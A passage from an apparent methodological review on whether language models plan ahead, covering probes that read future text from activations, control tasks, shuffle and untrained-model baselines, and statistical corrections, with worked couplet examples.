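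Other researchers later made the test more sensitive by fitting the autoregressive model to each participant's curve and then testing for a rhythm across participants. In simulations with ten participants, this version detected a variation of 15 points at least 90 percent of the time, while the earlier version, which averages the curves first, needed about 50 points. The simulations favoured the new version because each participant's rhythm started at a random point in its cycle, and averaging largely cancels such rhythms. The false-positive rate stayed below 5 percent between 3 and 20 cycles a second, but outside that range the autoregressive model fitted poorly and produced false rhythms.

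The researchers reanalysed three of the four data sets and found significant rhythms in 5 of 20 tests, where chance would give about one. The original analyses had found nine in the same 20 tests. The researchers corrected the p-values for the many frequencies in each test but not for the number of tests, and none of the five results would stay significant if a Bonferroni correction for the 20 tests were added. The new test also differs from the original analyses because it looks for rhythms of the same frequency in different people without requiring them to rise and fall together. The five results are some evidence that individual people's accuracy is rhythmic, but they do not confirm the rhythms originally reported.

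## Reading future text from activations, and what that can show

In the disputes over replay and action values, researchers often had to establish whether a statistical link existed. This is easier with language models, because a researcher can generate thousands of separate texts and test a probe on texts that weren't used to train it. Several groups have predicted later text from earlier activations well above chance. Interpreting these results is harder, because the prompt also contains information about what the model will write.

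### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether tokens beyond the next one can be recovered from the activation at a single token. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes *New* and then *York*, so they tried to recover *York* from the activation at *in*.

Their best method used GPT-J itself to read the activation. They copied the activation into a second run of the model and replaced the ordinary prompt with ten vectors, trained to make the second run's predictions match the original ones as closely as possible. With activations from the middle layers, this method predicted the token after next with more than 48 percent accuracy. A bigram model, which guesses from counts of neighbouring tokens, was right 20.1 percent of the time.

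The comparison shows that the activation holds more information than a table of word pairs could supply. But beating the bigram model is weak evidence that GPT-J has selected *York*, because the activation at *in* can also carry information about the sentence's subject, Madison Square Garden, which the bigram model lacks. As Pal and colleagues define the method, the second run also receives the correct tokens in between, so it doesn't have to recover a whole phrase from the activation alone.

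The 48 percent also overstates what the method would achieve on ordinary text, because the test used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy depended heavily on how predictable the text was, rising from 26 percent where GPT-J had less than 30 percent confidence in its next token to 95 percent where it had more than 90 percent. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues did not call their result planning.

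### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode whole paragraphs from a model's activations before the model wrote them. They say a model plans a paragraph if a researcher can decode its content in advance. This definition is the weakest of the five claims about planning, applied to a longer stretch of text.

The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, write up to a million texts, and saved its activations at the blank line before each paragraph. To decode the activations, they either copied them into a fresh run with an empty prompt and let the model continue, or trained a linear map from them to a vector that a separate program turns into text. They scored each decoded paragraph by converting it and the real paragraph into vectors and measuring their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

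| How the text was produced | Mean similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Model continues from an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Model continues from the copied activations | 0.43 |
| Model sees the first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
| Model sees all the preceding text and writes the paragraph again | 0.82 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations provide about as much information about the upcoming paragraph as seeing its first five tokens. They mostly recovered the paragraph's subject. When another language model graded the texts, 76 percent of those from the linear map were at least in a related field, compared with 4 percent of those from an empty prompt. But only 3 percent shared details of moderate depth with the real paragraph. That figure rose to 15 percent when they copied the activations, and to 79 percent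 when the model was given all the preceding text.

The prompts also supplied the subject, since each asked for a particular kind of document with a given title and a list of topics. Decoding an activation that held only the general subject would therefore produce a paragraph in the right field and easily beat a model given no information. Comparing against another paragraph from the same document would be a more demanding test.

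Another of their experiments suggests when the information becomes readable. They had Gemma-2-9B write paragraphs on two unrelated topics in turn, and decoded the activations around the break between them. Averaged over 20 pairs, the similarity of the decoded text to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. If the prompt named both topics, as it did in a related experiment, the second topic was available from the start but became easy to decode only when the model was about to write about it. Pochinkov and colleagues call the model "relatively myopic" for this reason.

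### Measuring information without a probe

A probe's score depends partly on the probe. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoid training one by measuring the mutual information between compressed codes for different parts of the computation:

I(*A*; *B*) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) log [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) p(*b*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. Suppose *A* and *B* can each take two equally likely values. Their mutual information is 1 bit if they always agree, about 0.28 bits if they agree 80 percent of the time, and zero if they are unrelated.

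They obtained the codes by training a network to compress a block of activations into one entry from a fixed list and then reconstruct the block from that entry. One code summarised the activations over the whole prompt, and another summarised the final activation behind each token the model then wrote. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and divided each result by the highest value in the same experiment. The numbers can therefore be used to see how information changes with distance within a task, but not to tell whether one task involves more planning than another.

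Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks. When the task was to continue a sentence in an invented grammar, the code for the prompt contained about a fifth as much information about the tenth token after the first as about the first. In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the links of a network in random order and the model writes a route from the start to the goal. On short routes, however, the code contained more information about the second stop than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

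In one version of the task, each network had two correct routes and a decoy, with no stops in common. The researchers looked at cases where the model wrote one of the correct routes. For models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, the code contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy when routes were short. When routes were long, the ratio was 1.45, and these models solved fewer problems.

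These results show that the models had computed something about the network beyond the next stop. But a model can't reliably choose the first stop without determining which of the start's neighbours lead to the goal. Information about the rest of the route therefore helps with the immediate prediction, and could be breadcrumbs as easily as pre-caching. The same applies to the unused route, since the model has to determine that both routes work, or at least that one does.

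### What the activation adds to the prompt

Like the activation at the line break of a couplet, every activation depends only on the text so far and the model's weights. This limits what any reading can show. Let *X* be the full text up to some position, *A* the activation there, and *Y* the text that the model writes afterwards. Let S(*Y* | *X*) stand for the uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *X*. The information that the activation adds is then

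I(*Y*; *A* | *X*) = S(*Y* | *X*) − S(*Y* | *X*, *A*)

Anyone with the text and the weights can compute *A*, so knowing *A* as well as *X* leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The two terms are equal, and

I(*Y*; *A* | *X*) = 0

This remains true when the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, because the random draws happen after the model has computed *A* and depend on *A* only through those probabilities. Suppose we run the couplet about *fright* twice, and the model ends the second line on *night* once and *light* once. The two runs differ only in random draws made after the model computed the activations at the line break. Those activations are therefore identical, and no probe on them could predict which of the two words would follow.

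It also follows that I(*Y*; *A*) can't exceed I(*Y*; *X*), so an ideal predictor that uses only the prompt would predict the later text at least as well as any probe on the activations. If a probe beats a particular prompt-only predictor, that predictor was not ideal.

A probe can still show that the model has made information easier to read. The prompt "17 × 24 =" determines the answer, 408, but a linear probe given only the tokens could not multiply numbers it had never seen together. If a linear probe can read the right products from the activations at the equals sign, including products that were not in the probe's training data, the model must have done most of the multiplication by then. This would not show whether the model uses the result to write the answer.

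A researcher can also measure how much information the activation gives about *Y* beyond one part of the prompt, *C*, such as the rhyme sound. This quantity, I(*Y*; *A* | *C*), can be greater than zero. In the couplet, the extra information might be a choice between *night* and *light*, or just the topic of the first line. The formula cannot distinguish between them, because both are functions of the prompt.

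Brains differ in this respect because nobody can record everything that has affected them. The same rat in the same place may choose a different arm of a maze on different trials, and its brain activity before the choice can carry information about the choice that the recorded inputs do not. I(*Y*; *A* | *X*) can therefore be greater than zero when *X* contains only what the experimenter recorded, and a neuroscientist who predicts the choice from brain activity may have learned something that no record of the experiment contains. A language model's activations may make its next paragraph much easier to predict, but they contain no information about that paragraph beyond what is already in the model's input.

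### How much of the work the probe does

How easily a researcher can read a property from an activation depends on the probe as well as the activation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which an activation preserves the whole input and a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. The probe would then be performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

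Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. If the real task is to identify each word's part of speech, the researcher creates a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. A word keeps the same label wherever it appears, so *dog* might always count as an adverb. These labels follow no rule, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a language model that predates today's large transformers.

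| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 percent | 71.2 percent | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 percent | 92.8 percent | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 percent | 80.6 percent | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks most informative. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

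*Pareto Probing* (2020) later argued against relying on one number and for weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, because it is easy to do well on either alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a more basic problem with control tasks. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on one, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn the random labels. But the labels depend on word identity, which activations usually contain, so a high control score may partly reflect how easily a probe can read the word.

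A control task for couplets could pair each word that ends a first line, such as *fright*, with a random word to end the second. If a probe learned these random endings about as well as the real ones, it would probably be memorising pairs of words. But high selectivity would not rule out a probe that reads only the cue, here the rhyme sound, because such a probe would also do well on the real endings and badly on the random ones.

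A control task is more informative when researchers build it around the cue they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. On average, the real probes beat the control probes by 0.284 on a Llama model's activations and by 0.263 on a Qwen model's, so they had learned more than position.

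### When the reader is a language model

Recent tools use a far more capable reader than a small probe. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that receives another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. This oracle is trained partly to predict the text that came before or after the activations. None of its training tasks tests whether the original model uses the information the oracle reads.

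*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns about "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from that text alone. In the couplet, an oracle that recovers "a sudden sense of fright" from the line break can work out a likely rhyme by itself. If it then predicts that the next line will end in *night*, that may be its own completion of the couplet rather than evidence that the model planned the word. A better oracle will give more accurate answers, but it will also be better at this kind of guessing.

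Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. These have two parts, one that turns an activation into a description and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. The researchers train both parts together, so a description has to contain enough information to recover the activation. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions indicate that Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end its line of a rhyming couplet with "rabbit".

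That example involves reading the activation without intervening on it. A description that mentions a rabbit could help rebuild the activation just because the activation holds a rhyme sound and a topic that both suggest the word. The intervention evidence for *rabbit* comes from an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a different tool. Nainani and colleagues recount that Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that model's features for *rabbit*, and the model ended its line with *habit* instead. To check the reading in Opus 4.6, a researcher could replace *rabbit* in the description with another word, rebuild the activation, put it back into the model and see whether the line changes.

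### Information that the model does not need

Even a correct reading can pick out information that plays no part in the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks on ordinary examples and another on an equal number of examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the second set.

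The researchers then probed both sets for tense, using new sentences in which it did vary. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.93 percent of the time after ordinary training and 82.79 percent after training in which tense was useless. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers started with random vectors instead, accuracy on tense for the same type of network fell from 82.48 to 61.4 percent, still above chance.

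These were small networks with a single task. A large language model has to predict almost every kind of text, so most properties that a probe can find probably help it predict some of that text. The equivalent risk is that the model computes a property routinely, or for some other prediction, and does not use it to predict the later word the researcher is studying.

Researchers can also misidentify what a feature represents. In *Can Transformers Plan in a Single Forward Pass?*, Shirsath (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B for three arguments for teaching logic in kindergarten, and looked for features that were active both before the first argument and during the third, but not in between. About 30 of some 16,000 features fit this pattern. Most of them responded to related words in both places, such as *kindergarten* and *playful*. One seemed to anticipate the phrase "a love of learning", but it also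 fired on unrelated topics and stopped firing when Shirsath changed the prompt more heavily. A search through thousands of features for a particular pattern will often find a match, whether or not the model plans.

### The exchange over response planning

Dong and colleagues gave eight models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained small probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which of four animals would appear. They trained others to predict the length of a response, the number of steps in a solution, the model's answer to a multiple-choice question after it had given an explanation, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts. The most direct test of whether a model uses such information came from a disagreement over the animal stories.

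The probes did better than random guessing on every classification task, and their estimates of length and number of steps correlated with the real values, most strongly in models trained to follow instructions. Dong and colleagues give several reasons for treating this as planning. Probes trained on one collection of prompts still worked on another. Within a family of models, probes generally did better on larger ones. And when models were asked to estimate the length of their own answers, they did much worse than the probes.

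Cues such as a story's setting or a problem's difficulty could explain all of these results. Such cues are predictive in any collection of prompts, and larger models may represent them more clearly. The models' poor estimates show that they can't report the information accurately, but not that the information is a plan. A random guess is also a very low baseline, because it doesn't use the story.

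Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local choices, and finally returns to the plan. But they had trained the probes at the end of the prompt, and the model may store the same information differently once it is writing, so accuracy could have dipped even if the information was still there.

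In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal test and added an intervention. They started with 1,000 stories and kept those in which a model produced one of its four most common animals, usually at least 600. They then trained similar probes. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues also studied, the F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Probes for two of the Qwen3 models scored near 0.6, and those for the others scored below 0.5.

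They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they replaced its activations at every layer of the prompt's last token with those from the second prompt. This guarantees that the next token is the one that followed the second prompt, and every later position that attends to the prompt's last token receives information from the second story. If the prompt's last token held the plan for the animal, the animal should change to the second story's.

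The animal changed to match the second story in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model tested, and it changed at all in fewer than 30 percent. Some of those matches may be accidental. If a disturbance changed the animal in 30 percent of cases, and the new animal were equally likely to be any of the other three, it would match the second story in 10 percent. The probe had found real information, but replacing everything at that token, including whatever the probe had read, rarely had the effect that replacing a plan would have.

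Hanna and Ameisen note that the intervention worked better on Llama-3-8B, the only one of their models that Dong and colleagues also used, than on the others. They could not run it on Qwen3-32B, one of the two Qwen models on which the probe did well, because their software did not support that model. They also note that if several features together determine the animal, an experimenter would have to find and change all of them.

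The experiment replaced the activations at every layer of the last token, so any features it missed must have been at other positions. The model could still attend to the rest of the first story while writing. The result is therefore strong evidence that the last token alone does not determine the animal, but weaker evidence that the model had no plan anywhere. Dong and colleagues had left open whether the representations influence what the model writes.

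Hanna and Ameisen think planning is unlikely here because the words before the animal are so general. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and many other animals could be small and curious. This is a good reason to doubt backward planning but a weaker reason to doubt forward planning, since a model could choose a fox early and still describe it in words that would suit a cat.

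## Building a chance baseline for a language model

Random guessing was an easy baseline for the animal probes to beat. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its probes classify descriptions by which of ten emotions they express. The best probe on the model's activations was right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 10.6 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. But a classifier that used only the words in the descriptions, with no language model, reached 54.6 percent, so about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over guessing was available from the words alone.

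### Six baselines

The table adapts the neuroscientists' controls to text. An activation's "future" is the feature of the following text that the probe is meant to predict. To swap futures, the researcher pairs each activation with the future from another prompt and scores the probe again. Baselines marked as proposals still need testing on claims about planning.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | Status |
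|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency: always guess the commonest words | How often each word occurs | Every link between a prompt and its future | Published, for lookahead |
| Futures swapped between any documents | The futures, and so their word frequencies | Every link between a prompt and its own future | Published, usually as shuffled labels |
| Futures swapped within a topic | The link through topic | Links through anything more specific | Proposal |
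| Futures swapped among prompts with the same cue | The link through that cue | Links through anything else, including other cues | Published for predicting failure in AI agents; a proposal for planning |
| A predictor that sees only the prompt text | Whatever the predictor can learn from the text | The model's own computation | Published, for lookahead only in simple forms |
| The same probe on an untrained copy of the model | The prompt, the architecture and the type of probe | Whatever the model learned in training | Published for other properties; a proposal for planning |

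Ma and Rui used the first baseline on ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, their probes did no better than a model based only on word frequencies, whereas the couplet probes did much better at a similar distance. This shows that activations do not generally reveal the eighth token ahead. The rhyme sound could still explain the couplet result, because ordinary text has no such cue.

Swapping futures between documents is the textual version of session permutation, which pairs neural activity with behaviour from another session. It has the same weakness as shuffling all eight final words in the earlier couplet example, because it removes the cue along with any plan. For prose, it is fairer to swap futures only between documents on the same topic. If a probe predicts the next paragraph of an essay on volcanoes, the researcher should compare its score on the real paragraph with its score on paragraphs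 from other essays about volcanoes. For couplets, the researcher should swap futures only between first lines with the same rhyme sound.

### Ten families of five words

Suppose a researcher collects couplets in ten rhyme families, each with five possible last words, and the model uses all 50 words equally often. If the researcher shuffles futures among all the couplets, a probe's guesses will match 2 percent of the time on average. A probe that detects only the rhyme family can narrow the last word to five options, so it will be right 20 percent of the time. On 200 test couplets, it will get about 40 right, compared with 4 after the global shuffle. This difference is about 18 standard deviations, but it gives no evidence that the model has chosen a word. If the researcher shuffles futures only within each family, the shuffled scores also average 20 percent, so the probe does no better than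 this baseline.

Now suppose the probe gets 35 percent right, or 70 of the 200. Swapping within families gives scores that average 40 with a standard deviation of about 5.7, so the activations must carry something besides the rhyme sound. That could be a chosen word or the topic, since a first line about illness makes *pain* a more likely ending than *rain*.

To check, the researcher trains a predictor on the text of the first lines alone. It gets 66 of the 200 couplets right (33 percent), four fewer than the probe. How meaningful that lead is depends on how often the two disagree. Suppose both are right on 50 couplets, only the probe is right on 20, only the text predictor is right on 16, and both are wrong on 114. Only the 36 couplets where one is right and the other wrong help show which is better. If the two were equally good, each of those couplets would be equally likely to favour either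 one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 16 would occur about 62 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap in accuracy runs from about −4 to +8 percentage points. At this rate of disagreement, the researcher would need about 3,500 test couplets for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of two points.

This comparison, known as McNemar's test, requires a record of which items each predictor got right. Ma and Rui did not keep this record for their probes, so they could calculate only approximate intervals for the gaps between them.

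A larger test set would measure the gap between the probe and the text predictor more precisely, but the gap would still not show whether the model had chosen a word. If the probe scores higher, that shows only that the text predictor is imperfect. Equal scores would not rule out a choice either, because a choice of *night* at the line break would depend on the prompt, and a good enough text predictor could learn to anticipate it.

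A text-only predictor is a more useful comparison when the obvious cues in the prompt are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that use a Llama model's activations to predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes identified the disguised requirement 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for two classifiers that saw only the text. The probes therefore used more than the surface cues those classifiers relied on. A researcher could also write misleading first lines for couplets, but would have to write them before seeing how the model ends the couplets. Selecting couplets because the text predictor got them wrong would make almost any probe look better.

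Another option is to train the baseline on the model's input embeddings, the vectors for each token before the first layer. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) does this for a robot-control model, testing whether probes on activations beat probes on embeddings. Since both are probes, a difference is more likely to come from the model's layers than from the choice of classifier. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe on embeddings scored 54.5 percent, close to the score of the words-only classifier.

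### Comparing like with like

The closest published match to the cue-matched swap comes from research on AI agents. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) asked whether a monitor can detect early that an agent's attempt at a task will fail. The cue here is the task itself, because some tasks are harder than others.

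In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second only once. A predictor that never looks at the attempts gives each one a score equal to its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Across all 20 attempts, its AUROC for ranking failures above successes, with ties counting half, is 0.9. Among attempts at the same task, it is 0.5, because they all get the same score. The two figures are related by

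pooled AUROC = *w* · (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) · (AUROC across tasks)

where *w* is the share of failure–success pairs that come from the same task. In the example *w* is 0.18. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was less than 0.0007, so the pooled score hardly depended on whether a monitor could tell a good attempt from a bad one.

They then trained probes on the activations of two open models working on software tasks. To test the probes, they shuffled successes and failures only among one model's attempts at the same task. The average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Only one combination of layer and time remained significant after correction, with an AUROC of 0.551. In the pooled comparison, a baseline based only on the attempt's current length beat the best probe on one of the models at every point tested. Probes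 that perform well across tasks may therefore be detecting little more than length or difficulty.

A cue-matched group should contain different prompts that share a cue, not repeated samples from one prompt. In couplets, repeated samples from one prompt have identical activations at the line break, so a probe can't tell them apart. Agents have the same limit before they act, because every attempt at a task starts from the same input. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a published monitor at that point, and its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.5.

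Matching on many cues at once can also leave too few couplets to swap within each group. For example, dividing 200 couplets by ten rhyme families and 20 topics leaves an average of one couplet per group. It is more practical to match on the strongest cue and use a text-only predictor to look for others.

### What an untrained model already contains

Repeating the probe on an untrained copy of the model tests whether the probe's success depends on anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many areas at once.

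The paper proposes running the full analysis on *B* copies of the model with random weights, then computing

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the false-positive rate from exceeding the threshold. The same formula works for shuffles.

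When the researchers applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using 100 random copies, much of the apparent evidence disappeared. Probes on every layer could tell whether a film review was positive or negative far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random processing. In a couplet, an untrained model's attention might likewise carry enough information about *fright* to the line break for a probe to learn which endings go with it.

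The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Randomising everything removes what the model learned about individual words, whereas keeping the trained embeddings shows what the later layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept the trained embeddings when testing whether a small Pythia model represents the locations of places. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent by the final layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the test was so precise that this modest improvement was highly significant, at about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

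Random controls matter for feature-based claims too, since researchers often identify a planning feature by the words it responds to or promotes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on randomised versions of them. They had another language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially larger ones. However, features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly responded to one or a few. A feature that fits the label *night* well may therefore only detect that word.

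Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model, keeping some of the autoencoder's weights at or near their random starting values during training. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of changing the model's output through the autoencoder's features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Even a successful intervention on a feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found a unit the model uses.

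Comparisons with untrained models can also mislead. *SAEBench* (2025) found that autoencoders for an untrained model beat those for the trained one on a measure of how much changing their features disturbed a probe. It warns against reading much into this, because the untrained model's probes were far less accurate to begin with. The main limitation for planning claims is that a trained model can beat its untrained copy just by representing rhyme sounds more clearly, so comparing the two can't replace the swap within rhyme families.

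### Prompts are the sample

The calculations for 200 couplets assumed that each came from a different prompt. Tokens from one document share a topic, a style and often whole phrases, so they are not independent samples. Ma and Rui's test on ordinary text used about 21,000 tokens from 200 held-out passages, or about 105 per passage, and their confidence intervals of about half a percentage point either way treat every token as independent. If a probe's successes on two tokens from the same passage have a correlation *ρ*, and each passage supplies *m* tokens, then

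effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of just 0.05, the 21,000 tokens would be equivalent to about 3,400 independent ones, and the interval would be about 1.2 points either way. Ma and Rui's finding that probes fail eight tokens ahead would still hold with this wider interval, but a small positive result might not.

Correlated items also cause problems when they appear in both the training and the test data, because a probe can then score well by matching material it was trained on. Everything from one prompt, including repeated samples and close paraphrases, should go on the same side of the split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* divides its data by question so that no probe is tested on a chain of reasoning it was trained on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues divide theirs by task. If many prompts follow the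 same template, the researcher should hold out whole templates as well.

If *fright* ends first lines of couplets in both the training and the test data, a probe can memorise that it often leads to *night*. The researcher can prevent this by keeping all first lines that end in *fright* for the test, so that the probe has to recognise the sound from training words such as *sight*. The training data must still include other couplets that end in *night*, because this kind of probe can't predict a word that was never an answer in training.

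Researchers should also estimate a score's uncertainty by resampling prompts. In a cluster bootstrap, they draw as many prompts as the test set contains, with replacement, and keep all the data from each one. They then recompute the probe's score, the baseline's score and the difference between them. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences gives a confidence interval. This interval accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for random variation in training the probe, so researchers should also retrain the probe on several splits.

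Ma and Rui used this method for their patching experiments, which had 20 completions for each of five pairs of prompts. At the best layer, patching Gemma-3-27B at the line break changed the rhyme 63 percent of the time. If the 100 completions were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 53 to 72 percent, but resampling by pair gave 48 to 78 percent. Even this wider interval is rough, because the bootstrap has only five pairs to resample.

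The choice of position can also leak information about the future. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure monitor that used the first 25 percent of each attempt. Its AUROC fell from 0.63 to 0.57 when it instead used a fixed number of turns, chosen to give it about the same amount of input. The 25 percent point depends on the attempt's final length, which is unknown while the attempt is running. A probe placed three tokens before the end of a line has the same problem, which can be avoided by placing it three tokens after a line break.

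### Correcting for the search

A researcher who tries 60 layers, five positions and four horizons runs 1,200 tests. If none of the activations contained the information, about 60 of these tests would still be significant at the 5 percent level.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/1,200, or about 0.00004. By the formula for p-values, the researcher would need almost 24,000 shuffles for any result to pass. Holm's method, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, is slightly more sensitive and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,200, the next with 0.05/1,199 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

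Both methods are stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, and neighbouring layers overlap a great deal, since each adds only a little to the residual stream. The maximum-score method from replay research handles this better. Adapting it to text is a proposal with four steps:

1. Train all the probes and store their guesses on held-out prompts.
2. Swap whole futures among prompts with the same cue, using the same swap for every layer, position and horizon.
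3. Convert each score into standard deviations above the shuffled average for its own combination of layer, position and horizon, because near words are always easier to predict than distant ones.
4. Record the highest converted score from each shuffle, and accept a real score only if it beats 95 percent of them.

The researcher doesn't have to retrain the probes, so a thousand shuffles take little compute. With plenty of prompts, it is simpler to choose the layer, position and horizon on one set and run a single test on another.

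Selecting the best layer also inflates the apparent size of an effect. For each model, Ma and Rui report the largest gap across layers between a probe at the line break and one at the first token of the second line. Their interval treats the layer as if they had chosen it in advance. Suppose a model has no real gap, but the measured gaps at 20 layers have independent random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The largest gap would then average about nine points. Much of the 11-point gap for the smallest Gemma model could therefore come from selection, although neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, which reduces the inflation. The 38-point gap for the largest Gemma model is far too large to explain this way.

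### Calibrating at both ends

The final check is to run the whole pipeline on cases where the answer is known, as Takigawa and colleagues did with scrambled bursts.

One proposed baseline for text has the language model read the first line of each couplet and a separate program write the second. The program chooses each word without looking ahead and ends the line with a word that fits both the rhyme and the topic. The researcher records the language model's activations at the line break and tests whether the pipeline detects a plan for the program's last word. Every detection is a false positive, because the language model's activations can't have caused a word that a different program wrote. A transformer whose training doesn't reward preparing for later tokens would be a second useful non-planner, closer in design to the models that researchers study.

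The program has to follow the topic as well as the sound. If it picked one of five rhymes at random, its lines would be like another draw from the swap within rhyme families, and the pipeline would report a plan about 5 percent of the time, whatever else was wrong with it. Takigawa and colleagues found the same problem when they scrambled their control data in the same way as the detector's own shuffle. Suppose that, with the topic-following program, the pipeline reports a plan in 60 of 100 separate collections of couplets. Its p-values may be valid for the hypothesis that only the rhyme sound matters, but as a test for planning it has a false-positive rate of 60 percent. The researcher would have to match the couplets by topic too and run the calibration again.

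To measure the detection rate, the researcher plants an artificial plan in the model's activations. For each first line, they pick one of the five rhymes at random and add a vector for that word to the activation at the line break. The vector can come from real activations recorded just before the model writes the word. Because the choice is random, it can't be predicted from the prompt. The remaining steps are the same as for the replay planted in MEG recordings. This method is also a proposal, and it tests only the probe. To calibrate interventions as well, the researcher would have to train the model to end its line on the planted word, so that the plan is both present and used.

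Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate the smallest effect that a test would detect 80 percent of the time as the chance level plus 2.80 standard errors. For their probes on one model, this gave an AUROC of 0.554, so they could rule out strong early signals but not a weak one of 0.53, for example. For 200 couplets from different prompts, with a chance level of 20 percent within families, the same formula gives an accuracy of about 28 percent. A probe would reach this accuracy if the activations determined the word in one couplet in ten and the probe guessed within the family for the rest. A Bonferroni correction for 1,200 tests raises the required accuracy to about 34 percent, and the activations would then have to determine the word in roughly one couplet in six.

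The planted signal shouldn't be too obvious. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their pipeline with a feature that directly encoded success or failure, which scored a perfect 1.0, and with random noise, which scored near chance. This shows that the code works, but not that it would find a faint signal among the many others in a real activation.

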